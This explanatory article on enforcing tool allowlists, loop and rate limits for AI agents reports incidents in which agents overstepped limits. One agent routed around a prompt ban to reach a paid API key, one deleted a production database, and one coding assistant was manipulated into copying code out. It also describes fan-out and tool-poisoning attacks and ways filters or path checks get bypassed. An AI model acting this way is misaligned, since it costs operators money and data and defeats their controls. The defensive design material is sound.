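# Standards for Tool Restrictions and Loop Limits in Autonomous AI Agents

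## What are tool allowlists and loop limits, and why do agents need them?

An autonomous AI agent is a program in which an AI model, usually a large language model, repeatedly chooses an action, a tool carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. A tool is a piece of software with a name and inputs, such as a function that reads a file or sends an email, and a tool call is a request to run one. A tool allowlist is a fixed list of the tool calls an agent may make, and software outside the model blocks any other call. A loop limit caps how many times an agent may repeat a step, a call or a whole cycle before that software stops it.

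Engineers have limited automatic machinery in similar ways for decades. Many industrial controllers contain a watchdog timer, which forces a reset or shutdown unless the supervised program signals it in time. Unlike most such programs, an agent generates its sequence of actions during the run, so a developer cannot tell from the code which tools it will call or how often. Companies are also giving agents more to do. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report from Google Cloud's security consultancy, describes a move within about a year from assistants that look up information to agents that change production settings and make API calls (requests from one program to another, for which the provider often charges).

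### The agent cycle

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, divides an agent system into layers: the model, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness (the program that runs the loop), and the tools. The allowlist and the loop limits belong to a component called the limiter, which is outside the model, either in the harness or between the harness and the tools.

In each turn of the cycle, the model receives the task and a record of everything that has happened so far, and outputs a request for a tool call. The limiter checks the request. If it passes, the tool runs, and the harness adds the result to the record and starts the next turn. The run ends when the model outputs a final answer instead of a request, or when the limiter stops it.

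Suppose a small firm has an agent that reminds customers about overdue invoices. Its allowlist permits only reading the invoice table and emailing customers on file. The limiter enforces that list and allows at most twenty requests per run and at most three identical ones. The model first requests the overdue invoices. This call is on the list and within the limits, so the limiter allows it, and the database returns three customers. The agent emails the first customer. The second customer's address field is empty, so the mail tool returns an error. The model then requests a change to the customer record to fill in an address. Changing records is not on the list, so the limiter refuses and returns the refusal to the model as the result of that turn. The model requests the email to the second customer twice more and gets the same error each time. When it makes the same request a fourth time,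 the limiter ends the run and passes the case to a clerk.

Even in this toy case, the rules need care. The refused request cost money because the model had to run to produce it. A limiter that counted only completed calls would let a model keep requesting a forbidden call forever. The third customer, whose address was fine, never got a reminder because the limiter ended the whole run when only one part had gone wrong.

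### Instructions in the prompt are not limits

A developer could write the same rules into the model's prompt, the text that sets out its task, telling it to use only two tools or give up after three attempts. Models often comply. But the model also processes the documents and tool results that accumulate during the run, and the prompt makes some outputs more likely without ruling any out. A limiter is ordinary code that compares a tool's name with a list and a counter with a maximum, and it gives the same answer every time. Dave Hayes of the software firm FusionAuth told ReversingLabs, a security company, that permissions determine what a fooled model may do, and that they can be deterministic even though the model is probabilistic.

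Improvado, a software company, wanted its agents to stay within a flat-rate subscription, but its only safeguard was a line in the system prompt forbidding the use of a paid API key. One night, the company reports, an agent that could not complete its run by the intended route rewrote its simulation code to reach the same models through a pay-per-call key in a local file. By morning the bill was $1,768. In a better-known case, an agent at PocketOS deleted a production database in nine seconds, despite written project rules. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue* discusses the incident with PocketOS's founder.

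These are companies' accounts of single episodes, so they don't provide a failure rate. But one failure is enough to show that an instruction in a prompt does not enforce a limit. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* reports that a roundup of incidents from the third quarter of 2026 similarly concluded that prompt-level restrictions alone cannot reliably contain autonomous agents. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes rankings of software risks, produced the roundup.

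The Improvado case also suggests that a limiter works only if every route to a tool passes through it. An agent that can run arbitrary code and read a key from disk can reach a paid service without going through the limiter. One common design therefore routes all tool traffic through a relay called a proxy. PolicyLayer, which sells one, gives an example policy that caps a session at 500 calls and allows every tool by default. Because this policy has a loop limit but no allowlist, it would not have protected the PocketOS database.

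### The accounting agent

The opposite gap, tool access with no effective cap on use, was behind one of the more expensive incidents of 2026. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026), citing Mandiant's report, describes an accounting agent that got caught in a loop and sent over 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour. The loop, which involved no attacker, ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges and disrupted live business transactions.

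*One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026), a blog post that paraphrases the same report, describes the trigger. The agent was reconciling ledger anomalies at a financial-services provider when it encountered a corrupted null value (a null marks a missing database entry). The formatting tool it called to handle the record failed. The agent then kept generating corrections, each of which set off more paid calls.

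The run averaged more than four calls a second, at roughly $3.30 a call. If the calls were evenly spaced and equally priced, a cap of 200 calls would have ended the run within its first minute, at a cost of under $700. Churchill proposes such a cap, checked before each billable call so that the agent never makes the call that would exceed it.

The limiter's placement matters because spending data arrives late. On Amazon's cloud, according to InfoQ (2026), a call appears in the activity log within minutes, but its cost appears in the billing data a day later. The accounting agent's run lasted less than an hour, so a spending alert would have reached its owners long after the run ended. A limiter that keeps its own count can act without waiting for billing data.

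A cap would have limited the cost, but the agent could still have changed the ledger before reaching it. Churchill notes that the agent had direct write access to internal billing databases, although its task required it at most to propose corrections. Without that access, the loop would still have wasted money but could not have altered live records. It also matters how narrowly allowlist entries are defined. In a test that Help Net Security also describes, Mandiant's staff persuaded a company's internal coding assistant to copy sensitive code to an outside account on GitHub, a code-hosting site. The company had approved GitHub as a destination without restricting the approval to its own account.

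### A poisoned source, and OWASP's ranking

An attacker can also cause a runaway loop deliberately. The security vendor Forcepoint simulated one such attack, called agent-tool fan-out, according to SC Media. The target was a research assistant told to follow up related topics. The attacker controlled a source that answered every query with a padded list of further topics, so each call led to several more. If every result named five new topics, for example, the agent would pass 500 calls in the fourth round of follow-ups (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 = 781).

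Without limits, the simulated agent made 500 tool calls, which cost $10. Forcepoint then limited how many calls the agent could make and how many layers deep it could follow topics, and added a "circuit breaker" that stops a run when tasks multiply too fast. With these controls, the agent made one call, which cost $0.02.

The contrast is best read only as an illustration of the mechanism. Forcepoint's researcher Jyotika Singh told SC Media that the company had chosen both the price per call and the ceiling of 500 for the demonstration, so the "unlimited" run stopped at a limit Forcepoint had set. The tool was a simulated lookup, and the company had not seen this particular attack in the wild. Forcepoint also switched on three controls together, so their effects can't be separated. Both figures come from poisoned runs. An agent that stops after one call is safe from fan-out but may not be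 much use for research, and the demonstration doesn't show how often the same settings would cut off an honest query.

Forcepoint took its scenario from the 2026 edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications, which OWASP (2026) dates to August 3. The relevant entry is "unbounded consumption", which covers applications that lack proper controls on the resources they use. It rose from tenth place in 2025 to sixth. (ReversingLabs's account implies seventh, but SC Media also lists it sixth, ahead of misinformation.) "Excessive agency" rose from sixth to third. It covers agents with more permissions or autonomy than they need, so it is closer to what allowlists address.

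These ranks mainly reflect what practitioners worry about. According to ReversingLabs, practitioners' votes made up three-quarters of the score, and incident records made up the rest. This was the first edition to use incident data. The project collected 7,714 records, of which 6,639 had enough detail to sort.

OWASP's entry also explains why counting calls may not be enough. As an agent's record grows, the model has more text to process on each turn. In OWASP's example, which SC Media quotes, the cost rises from about $0.001 on the first turn to about $0.50 by the hundredth, though no single request looks abnormal. If the rise is steady, the hundred turns cost around $25, compared with ten cents if every turn cost the same as the first. Operators therefore combine a cap on calls, a rate limit on calls within a period of time, and a budget in tokens (the units of text by which providers charge)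 or in money.

Not everyone thinks more controls are the answer. Larry Maccherone, founder of the software firm Lumenize, argued to ReversingLabs that an agent generates its behaviour afresh on every run, so nobody can approve it in advance. He would rather have systems that detect a failure quickly, find its cause and adapt. His objection has some force against elaborate approval rules, but less against a loop counter, which doesn't require predicting what the agent will do. It also raises the question of whether a limiter could detect that a run has failed, instead of stopping it after an arbitrary number of iterations.

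### Why no general test separates stuck from slow

No test can take any program and any input and report, correctly and in finite time, whether the program will eventually stop. This result, that the halting problem is unsolvable, goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

To prove this, suppose the test exists and call it H. A second program, D, can then take the text of any program P and use H to find out whether P stops when it receives its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D runs on its own text, H's output about D is therefore wrong in both cases, so H cannot exist.

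The theorem rules out a test that works for every program, but partial tests are possible, and many programs can be proven to stop. A computer also has finite memory, so a closed program that returns to exactly the same state must repeat itself forever, and in principle an observer could wait for that to happen. In practice, a memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states, far too many to wait through. An agent also isn't a closed program. Its tools read databases and websites that change, and the model's outputs are usually somewhat random. A call that has failed nine times may succeed on the tenth because a server has come back.

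Checking for repetition helps detect some loops, including the invoice agent's, but it can also raise false alarms and miss other loops. An agent that checks every minute whether a long job has finished repeats itself exactly, even though it is working properly. The research assistant in Forcepoint's simulation could go on forever without repeating itself, since every topic would be new. Waiting can confirm that a run finishes, but it can't show that a run will never finish, because the next call might always be the last one needed.

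A loop limit therefore reflects how much loss an operator will accept, and reaching it doesn't prove that the agent has gone wrong. If *N* is the cap on calls and *c* is the most that one call can cost, a run can lose at most *N* × *c*. If an operator is prepared to lose $500 and calls cost about $3.30 each, the accounting agent's average, the cap would be about 150. A stuck run would then waste up to $500 before the limiter stopped it, and a run that was working properly but needed 151 calls would stop one call short of finishing.

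The calculation works only if *c* has a maximum. If costs rise during the run, the operator has to cap spending directly. No limit on the number of calls keeps the loss acceptable when one call can delete a production database, so the operator has to leave that call off the allowlist.

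## How is a tool allowlist written so that it can be enforced?

Security standards already define allowlists for ordinary software. In 2015 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to them, Special Publication 800-167, under the older name "application whitelisting". Such a list specifies which programs and program components may run on a computer. Control CM-7(5) in NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, requires an organisation to identify the programs it authorises, block all others by default, and review the list at an interval it chooses.

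Program files suit allowlisting because their contents stay the same from one run to the next. Software can recognise a file by its path, its name, its publisher's digital signature or a cryptographic hash, which is a short fingerprint of the contents. An attacker can put a different file under an approved name, but changing even one byte changes the hash. The computer usually checks the file once, when the program starts, and then lets the program do whatever its user's permissions allow.

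Every tool call needs to be checked, because the same tool can be harmless in one call and ruinous in the next. The model generates the arguments (the values it passes to the tool) during the run, so nobody can list all the acceptable calls beforehand. An allowlist entry therefore has to describe a set of calls, using conditions on the arguments and the circumstances. The tool may also run on another company's server, where the operator has no file to fingerprint.

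### The parts of an entry

Consider an agent in a company's accounts department that may read the supplier ledger and draft payments but may not send them. The entry for drafting could look like this:

| Part of the entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Tool identity and version | `draft_payment`, as approved on 1 September |
| Permitted arguments | A supplier on the approved list; an amount up to $10,000 |
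| Resources reached | The drafts queue of the payments system |
| Task and user | Weekly supplier payments, started by an accounts clerk |
| Required state | The agent has read the ledger during this run |
| Outcome | Allow |

A second entry repeats these conditions for amounts above $10,000, with the outcome "ask", which holds the call until a clerk approves it. A third entry allows `read_ledger`. The list ends with a default rule that makes the limiter deny any call that no entry covers.

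Each part of the entry closes a gap. The GitHub approval in Mandiant's test lacked a condition on the resource. If the entry didn't specify the task and user, a trainee in another department could start the agent and get the clerk's powers. Without the required state, the agent could draft payments before reading the ledger, using figures the model had invented.

### A formal version

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, give a compact formal statement of such a check. Agentao is an open-source harness with a limiter built in, and its authors work at institutions under China's Ministry of Public Security. The limiter computes a decision function:

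D : T × A × Σ × P → {ALLOW, PROMPT, DENY}

Here T is the set of tools, A the possible arguments, Σ the current state of the run and P the active policy. The function takes one of each and returns an outcome, where PROMPT means asking a person. A policy contains rules of the form

r = ⟨qₙ, qₐ, qₛ, o⟩

in which qₙ is a yes-or-no test on the tool's name, qₐ a test on the arguments, qₛ a test on the state, and o the outcome. A rule matches a call only if the call passes all three tests.

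The order in which rules are checked also affects the result. Agentao first denies anything on a built-in list of unsafe actions, then any call that would change something while the agent is in read-only mode, then any call denied for this run. Next it checks the rules of the host (the application that contains the agent) and applies the first one that matches. If none matches, it checks the rules that come with the agent's current mode. If there is still no match, Agentao sends the call to a person if the developer has flagged the tool for confirmation, and otherwise allows it.

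Agentao rejects tools it doesn't recognise, but it allows a tool that the developer has registered and that no rule or flag covers. This falls short of NIST's deny-by-default requirement. An operator can fix this by adding a final host rule that always matches and returns DENY, although the mode's own rules then never apply.

### Three calls judged against the list

Suppose the operator of the payments agent writes the list as host rules in this order: `read_ledger`, drafts up to $10,000, drafts above $10,000, and the final denial. A clerk starts the weekly run, and the agent reads the ledger.

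The model then requests a $2,400 draft to supplier 118 for invoice 4471. The name, arguments and state all satisfy the rule for small drafts, so the limiter allows the call.

Its next request is a $14,000 draft to the same supplier for invoice 4480. The amount is too large for the small-draft rule but matches the next rule, so the limiter sends the request to the clerk, who sees the supplier, the invoice and the amount before deciding.

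Finally, the model requests `send_payment` for the $2,400 draft. The developer registered this tool along with everything else on the payments server. Only the final rule matches, so the limiter denies the call. Without that rule, Agentao would have sent the money, because no flag on the tool or mode rule would have stopped it.

If invoice 4471 was for $240, the limiter would still have allowed a draft for ten times the amount owed. The operator wants to require that the draft amount equal the invoice balance, but Agentao's rule form tests the arguments and the state separately and cannot compare them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) defines a test over the action and the session's history together, which could make the comparison. A simpler remedy is to change the tool so that it accepts only an invoice number and looks up the supplier and amount itself, which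 prevents the model from requesting a wrong amount.

A condition is also only as reliable as the source of its facts. In one of Jin and colleagues' examples, a customer-support agent may send a reply if its "confidence" is at least 0.9. But the model itself proposes that value as an argument, so a model that an attacker has fooled can set it to 0.95. The limiter should rely on facts that it has recorded or looked up itself, such as whether the ledger call succeeded.

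The outcome "ask" has limits too. Errico warns that agents can perform hundreds of actions a minute, and that at this rate reviewers start approving requests without reading them. A run that starts overnight may have nobody to ask. Jin and colleagues describe a scheduled report where the host sets the permissions in advance and the run fails visibly if a request is denied. An entry that ends in "ask" therefore needs a time limit and a fallback, and for payments the fallback should be denial.

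### Policy languages

In practice, operators often write such rules in a policy language, which keeps them separate from the agent's code. Two common ones are Cedar, which Amazon developed, and Rego, the language of an open-source program called Open Policy Agent. In Cedar, part of the payments list could read:

```
permit (
  principal in Group::"accounts-clerks",
  action == Action::"DraftPayment",
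  resource == Queue::"supplier-drafts"
) when {
  context.amount <= 10000 && context.ledgerRead
};

forbid (principal, action == Action::"SendPayment", resource);
```

Cedar denies every request that no `permit` rule matches, and a matching `forbid` rule overrides any number of permits. Rule order makes no difference, so if a `forbid` rule blocks sending, a colleague who later adds a broad permit at the top of the file cannot accidentally enable it. But Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so the operator has to build "ask" separately.

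A Rego policy can return any data, including a verdict such as "escalate". If no rule applies and the policy sets no default, the result is undefined, and the limiter must treat it as a denial.

### Every call has to pass the check

Every route to a tool must pass through the limiter. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder named this principle "complete mediation" in 1975, meaning that a system checks every access to every object. James Anderson had described the component that does this, the reference monitor, in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. Programs must not be able to bypass or alter it, and it must be small enough for people to verify.

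Research on agents often takes this property for granted. *ActGov* (Zhang, Peng et al., 2026), a system for checking tool calls, assumes that no action has outside effects before it passes the check. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin et al., 2026), a monitor for coding agents developed mainly at Google, assumes that an attacker can control the agent but cannot bypass the monitor. The operator has to make these assumptions true, usually by keeping every password and key in the limiter, out of reach of an agent like Improvado's, and by blocking all network traffic from the agent's machine except to the limiter.

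Errico lists four places for the check, which differ in how easily an agent can avoid them. A gateway handles traffic in one protocol and misses calls that travel another way. A check in the agent's own software library can examine each call in detail, but code that doesn't use the library never triggers it. A monitor in the operating system's kernel can catch nearly every file and network operation, but it has to infer what they mean for the business. Finally, the vendor of the agent platform can build the check in, which leaves the operator dependent on the vendor.

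The limiter must also make sure that the call it checks is the call that runs. Suppose an entry permits writing to any path that starts with `scratch/`. The path `scratch/../data/servers.csv` passes that test, but it leads to a file in a different folder. The limiter has to resolve a path to its standard form before testing it, and pass the resolved path to the tool. Resolving the path doesn't catch hard links, which can give a file a second name in a permitted folder. Sistla and colleagues report that early versions of their system missed them.

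### Pinning a tool that can change

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between agents and tool servers. The server sends each tool's name, description and input format, and can change them later. The model processes the description as part of its input, so a malicious server can hide instructions in it. Jin and colleagues list this attack, called tool poisoning, among the threats to an agent runtime.

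Pinning is the counterpart of NIST's file hash. When a person approves the tool, the limiter computes a hash of its name, description and input format, and stores it in the entry. It recomputes the hash at each connection and whenever the server announces a change. If the hashes differ, the limiter treats the tool as unlisted until someone approves the new version. Neither Agentao's rule form nor Errico's record of an action has a field for a tool's version, so in both designs this check would have to happen when the agent loads its tools.

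A hash of the definition doesn't cover the code behind it. The operator of a remote server could make `draft_payment` start sending money without changing its description. Jin and colleagues accept that once a runtime has authorised a request, it cannot guarantee how an outside service behaves. The accounts department could get closer to that guarantee by running the tool on its own machine from a pinned file, or by using a bank credential that doesn't permit sending.

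### When one tool can do everything

A shell is a program that runs whatever commands it receives. If an allowlist permits a tool called `run_shell`, the agent can use it to copy files, contact websites and start other programs. Checking the tool's name then excludes almost nothing, so enforcing the list depends on checking the argument, which is itself a program. No general test can determine from a program's text whether it will ever open a particular file, for the same reason that none can determine whether it will stop.

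Filtering the text for dangerous words isn't reliable either. One of Errico's example rules blocks any database query that matches the words DROP DATABASE. Database languages generally ignore capitalization, so `drop database` would get through unless the filter ignores it too. The filter would also miss a query that deletes every row from every table, because that query contains neither word.

Sistla and colleagues write the same policy in several systems to show how much the choice of tool and language matters. In their example, an agent is allowed to read `data/servers.csv`, a confidential inventory, and to upload a harmless report to GitHub. The agent uploads the report, overwrites it with the inventory, and runs the same upload command again. The limiter should allow the first upload and deny the second.

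OpenShell, from Nvidia, confines the agent to listed folders and internet addresses. Every step stays within those limits, so OpenShell allows both uploads. Cedar evaluates each request separately, and it also allows both because the requests are identical. Dogwood, Amazon's extension of Cedar, adds conditions on past events. If the agent has separate tools for copying and writing files, a Dogwood rule can deny the upload of a file that received a copy of the inventory. The copy must have happened within a time window, which by default can be at most 24 hours. If the agent has only a shell, the rule has to contain the exact copy command, so a different command with the same effect evades it.

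A Dogwood rule for files copied once misses an inventory that passes through a temporary file, so the author needs a second rule for two copies, a third for three, and so on. With *m* kinds of copying action and chains of up to *k* steps, the policy needs m + m² + … + mᵏ patterns, which is 120 for three kinds of action and four steps. A broad rule against uploading anything written after the agent read the inventory would catch every chain, but it would also block harmless files. Amazon's companion shell, Strands Box, helps by recording which files each command reads and writes, but the record doesn't cover programs such as the archiving tool `tar`.

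Tether checks the effects of a command instead of its name. It runs the command in a disposable copy of the file system, holds back network requests, and traces the command's calls to the operating system. It translates these calls into eleven basic actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload", and checks them against the policy. If the policy permits them all, Tether applies the changes to the real file system and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both. Each file also carries a confidentiality label that moves with its contents, so one rule covers any number of copies.

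This approach also has drawbacks. Tether cannot detect which data a program actually used, so it treats every file the program opened as used. A search through the whole disk opens secret files, and Tether then blocks later actions even if the search never used their contents. It also cannot recognise a malicious edit to a file the agent is allowed to change.

Tether's developers made the comparison, and they chose an example about data flow, which is what Tether tracks. Cedar is still a reasonable choice for the payments agent, which has three narrow tools and no shell. A simple list works again where an operator can replace a general tool with a few specific ones. Coding agents often need a shell, so their operators need a sandbox or a monitor of effects as well as a list.

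### Three specifications for the check

Policy languages don't define when an agent should consult the policy or what information the agent should pass along. At least three published specifications address this, and two of them share the initials ACS.

| | Agent Control Specification | Agent Control Standard | AARM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is behind it | Microsoft | Staff of the security firm Zenity; now an OWASP project | Herman Errico, an independent researcher |
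| What it standardises | Eight checkpoints, the input to the policy engine, and the handling of verdicts | Checkpoints in agent platforms, activity logs, and an inventory of an agent's parts | The components of a compliant system, its records, and minimum requirements |
| Outcomes | Allow, warn, deny, escalate | Allow, deny, modify | Allow, deny, modify, step up, defer |
| What the implementer supplies | The rules, the facts about the run, and the enforcement | The rules, and checkpoints in each platform | The rules, the policy language, and the software |

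Microsoft's specification places checkpoints at the agent's start and shutdown, at the user's input and the final output, and before and after each model call and tool call. A tool allowlist belongs at the checkpoint before a tool call. A configuration file called the manifest connects each checkpoint to a policy. In Microsoft's example, a Rego policy stops an email agent from writing to outside recipients, and the same files produce the same verdict in Python and Node programs. If the policy or its inputs fail, the specification provides for failing closed, which means blocking the action rather than allowing it.

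Each evaluation is independent, so any information the policy uses about earlier calls must be in a snapshot that the host provides. The payments condition "has read the ledger" therefore works only if the host's developer has written code to record that fact. A condition that depends on the number of earlier calls likewise requires code to count them.

The Agent Control Standard (ACS) appeared in May 2026. Its checkpoints also apply when an agent stores a memory, runs code or starts a sub-agent. The "modify" verdict lets a policy change a call before it runs, for instance by removing an outside address from an email. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced that the standard had been donated to it. The project's *Agent Control Standard (ACS)* page presents the standard as a way to make controls portable between agent frameworks. This portability depends on the platforms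 adding the checkpoints. In one GitHub copy of ACS, which may be out of date, the roadmap leaves support for "deny" and "modify" in MCP to the third version.

Errico's AARM has the broadest scope but the least backing. It specifies what a system must do, but not how. Each rule has a match test, a decision and a priority that settles conflicts. Decisions include "step up", which asks for a person's approval, and "defer", which suspends a call until more information arrives. AARM also calls for checks on whether an action fits the user's original request, by measuring the "semantic distance" between them. Two compliant products could calculate that distance differently and reach opposite decisions on the same call. An inspector can test an amount limit by sending one call just below it and one just above, but a semantic distance limit is much harder to test.

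None of the three provides the allowlist itself, so an operator could install any of them and write a rule that allows everything. Moving a policy from one to another is also hard because they define different outcomes. AARM has no equivalent of "warn", and Microsoft's specification has no equivalent of "defer".

### One fixed list, or a list for each task

A fixed list stays the same whatever the user requests, so people can review it, give it a version number and test it. Its main weakness is breadth. If an office assistant handles twenty kinds of task, the list has to include every tool that any of them needs. The assistant then has permission to email customers even when it is only summarising a web page, and an attacker can try to exploit that permission with text hidden on the page. Zhang and colleagues add that fixed plans and rules are brittle in long jobs, where the next step depends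 on what the last tool returned.

The ActGov system links each user request to the fewest tools and resources it needs. It also applies global rules, such as a ban on outbound network actions that stem from untrusted content, and adds conditions in some cases, such as when the origin of an argument is uncertain. A language model drafts the rules before deployment. A program called a solver then searches for cases where the rules would break a stated safety property, and administrators confirm the result. During a run, ordinary code makes the decision, but a language model still supplies some of the facts, including whether an argument came from an untrusted source. If the model gets this wrong, the code applies the rule to incorrect information, even if the rule itself is sound.

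In their experiments, Sistla and colleagues used the same 24 rules for every task but took the confidentiality labels and the permitted folders and hosts from each task's description. Writing such rules takes effort. The researchers note that the security community took about five years to develop practical policies for SELinux, a system of access rules for Linux.

A limiter can combine the two kinds of list by allowing only calls that are on both the fixed list *F* and the current task's list *T* (F ∩ T). A mistake in *T* may block legitimate work or leave the agent with more of *F* than it needs, but it can never permit a call outside *F*. ActGov similarly requires a call to fall within the task's permissions and satisfy the global rules. Tether has a similar "require" clause, and its developers used a proof checker to show that no other rule can override a policy the clause names.

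Some designs let the task widen the list instead. Under AARM, a request to "clean up my test data" can lead the system to allow a deletion it would deny by default, or to ask the user about it. This avoids pointless refusals, but misreading the request can destroy data. A fixed list is enough for the payments agent, which has only one task. A general assistant is safer with a fixed list that people have approved, plus a task list that can only narrow it. The limiter should set the task list from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, so that a planted instruction cannot influence it.

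## How are repetition and rate limits written?

An allowlist specifies which calls an agent may make, but to limit repetition an operator must choose a quantity to count, and any choice misses some kinds of runaway behavior.

| Quantity with a cap | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | A long chain of model requests | A few steps that each start many tool calls |
| Calls to one tool | Heavy use of an expensive tool, even with new arguments | A loop that moves between tools |
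| Identical calls | A retry that never changes | A retry with different wording |
| Recursion depth | Agents that start agents that start more agents | One agent that starts a thousand others directly |
| Sub-agents running at once | A sudden fan-out | A long series of sub-agents, one after another |
| Calls in a stretch of time | A fast loop | A slow loop |
| Elapsed time | A slow loop or a stalled call | A fast, expensive loop |
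| Tokens | A growing record or oversized tool results | Costly or harmful tools that return little text |
| Money | An expensive mix of calls | Harmful actions that cost nothing, such as emails |

A rate limit can miss a slow loop. *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, describes an app in which the model kept calling a tool for hours, in some cases for 37. The same prompt finished within seconds when the user ran it again a few minutes later. On one day the app made 83 calls to the model, which cost more than £400. This is one customer's account and doesn't establish the cause. But 83 calls a day is fewer than four an hour, so a rate limit loose enough for ordinary work would not have stopped them. A one-hour limit on each run would have ended the longest loops, but it would not have stopped the accounting agent, whose whole run took less than an hour.

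The term "step" is also imprecise. LangGraph, a framework for building agents from the software company LangChain, counts "super-steps". According to LangChain's *Graph API*, parts of the program that run in parallel share one super-step. In *What does recursionLimit actually count in createAgent?*, on the company's forum, nirgi reported that a run with 17 model calls and 60 tool calls stayed under a limit of 50.

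A reply to nirgi explains that each model call takes one super-step, and so does each round of tool calls, however many calls it contains. A simple run with *N* model calls therefore takes 2*N* super-steps, or 34 in this case. If the developer adds a piece of code that runs before every model call, each turn takes three super-steps, and a limit of 50 allows 16 model calls instead of 25. If a round can contain up to *k* parallel tool calls, the run can make up to *k*(*N* − 1) tool calls, so a step limit bounds the loss only if the operator also caps *k*.

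Depth limits have a similar gap. *Infinite recursion protection*, part of the manual for the app-building service Bubble, defines depth as the number of times in a row that workflows schedule themselves or one another. By that measure, an agent that directly starts 1,000 sub-agents reaches only depth one. A cap on children per agent helps, but five children each over four levels still allow 781 agents, calculated as in the fan-out example.

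An agent's record keeps growing, as in OWASP's example, so token counts rise faster than step counts. Strands Agents, another framework, warns that its token total compounds. If the input starts at *s* tokens and each turn adds *a*, then *n* turns use *n*·*s* + *a*·*n*(*n* − 1)/2 input tokens. With *s* = 1,000 and *a* = 500, ten turns use 32,500 tokens and a hundred turns use about 2.6 million, 79 times as many.

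Usage can also exceed a budget if the limiter counts the tokens a request uses only afterwards. Zuplo, which sells software for managing API traffic, describes a token limit of this kind. If a user has used 95,000 of 100,000 tokens, the limiter allows the next request, and an 8,000-token request would bring the total to 103,000. Several requests running at once could each add to the excess.

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, instead propose reserving the most a model call could cost before sending it. If the budget is *B*, the maximum cost is *q*, and the amount already spent or reserved is *u*, the limiter allows the call only if *u* + *q* ≤ *B*. After the call, it replaces the reservation with the actual cost. The total can never exceed *B*, but the limiter will refuse some calls that would have fit. A tool can run without consuming model tokens, so Chen and colleagues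 keep separate limits on the number of tool calls, their duration and the size of their results.

### Three ways to limit a rate

"Ten calls a minute" can mean at least three different rules. One is a **fixed window**, where the limiter divides time into blocks, such as clock minutes, and resets its count to zero at the start of each block. Another is a **sliding window**, where the limiter responds to each request by discarding the times of calls that are at least 60 seconds old, and allows the new call if fewer than ten remain.

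A **token bucket** is a store of permits. (These tokens have nothing to do with the units of text that a model processes.) The bucket holds at most *b* permits and refills at a steady rate *r*. When a request arrives, the limiter computes

level = min(*b*, old level + *r* × time since the last update)

If the level is at least 1, the limiter allows the call and subtracts 1. Otherwise it refuses. In any interval of length *t*, the bucket starts with at most *b* permits and gains at most *r*·*t* more, and every call uses one. So the number of calls in the interval is at most

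*b* + *r*·*t*

In this example, an agent makes three bursts of calls, at one call a second within each burst. Each limiter is set to ten calls a minute. The bucket holds *b* = 10 permits, starts full and gains a permit every six seconds. The agent doesn't retry refused calls, and the limiters don't count them.

| Calls requested | Fixed window allows | Sliding window allows | Token bucket allows |
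|---|---|---|---|
| 10, from 0:50 to 0:59 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10, from 1:00 to 1:09 | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 5, from 1:52 to 1:56 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Total: 25 | 20 | 15 | 18 |

The fixed window allows 20 calls in 20 seconds because the first two bursts fall on either side of a minute boundary. It then rejects the last five calls, even though the agent paused for over 40 seconds before making them, because the second burst used up that minute's allowance. The sliding window never allows more than ten calls in any 60 seconds.

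The bucket refills during the first burst and has 1.5 permits left when the burst ends. It then allows calls at 1:00, 1:02 and 1:08, for a total of 13 calls in the 18 seconds from the first call, which is exactly the bound of 10 + 3. Over a full minute the bound is 20, so an operator who wants no more than ten calls in *any* minute needs a smaller bucket, for example *b* = 4 with six new permits a minute.

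If the sliding window counted refused calls, an agent that retried every second would keep the window full and never get another call through.

Unlike a fixed limit, the bucket lets the operator set the burst and the long-run rate separately. Zuplo notes that an agent may chain fifty calls in ten seconds and then do nothing for an hour. A fixed limit of 50 calls a minute allows this burst, but also allows 3,000 calls an hour. A bucket with *b* = 50 and one new permit a minute allows the same burst but at most 110 calls in any hour. For conversational agents, Zuplo recommends combining a generous limit per minute with a tighter one per hour.

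None of these algorithms limits the total number of calls. In the example, the bucket with ten permits a minute allows up to 14,410 calls a day. At the accounting agent's $3.30 a call, those would cost about $47,600, almost as much as the original bill. In a single hour, however, the bucket allows at most 610 calls, costing about $2,000. A rate limit thus gives people time to notice and intervene. AWS's *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, lists using rate limits only to control costs as a common mistake, because a runaway loop can then affect other systems before anyone responds.

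### How repeat detection works

A limiter that looks for repetition can stop a stuck agent well before it uses up a budget. Take the invoice agent, which kept trying to email a customer whose address field was empty. A detector could handle those calls as follows:

1. **Normalise the arguments.** The limiter sorts the fields into a fixed order, fills in default values, and removes anything that changes on every call without affecting its meaning, such as a request number.
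2. **Hash the call.** It hashes the tool's name and the normalised arguments together, so that equivalent calls produce the same value.
3. **Hash the result.** When the tool returns, the limiter does the same for the result. If the error message includes the time, it has to remove the time first, or every failure will look new.
4. **Compare with recent calls.** It stores both hashes as a pair and looks for repeats among the pairs from this run.
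5. **Check for a change of state.** If the result has changed, or the run has altered a relevant file or record, the repeated call may be making progress.

Comparing each call only with the one before it misses an agent that alternates between two calls, such as editing a file and then undoing the edit. The limiter can catch longer cycles by comparing each call with the one *p* places earlier, for every *p* up to about five. Let *e*ᵢ be the pair of hashes for call *i*. The last *m*·*p* calls are *m* rounds of a cycle of length *p* if *e*ᵢ = *e*ᵢ₋ₚ for each of the last (*m* − 1)·*p* calls. For the sequence A B A B A B, *p* is 2 and *m* is 3, so each of the last four calls matches the one two places earlier.

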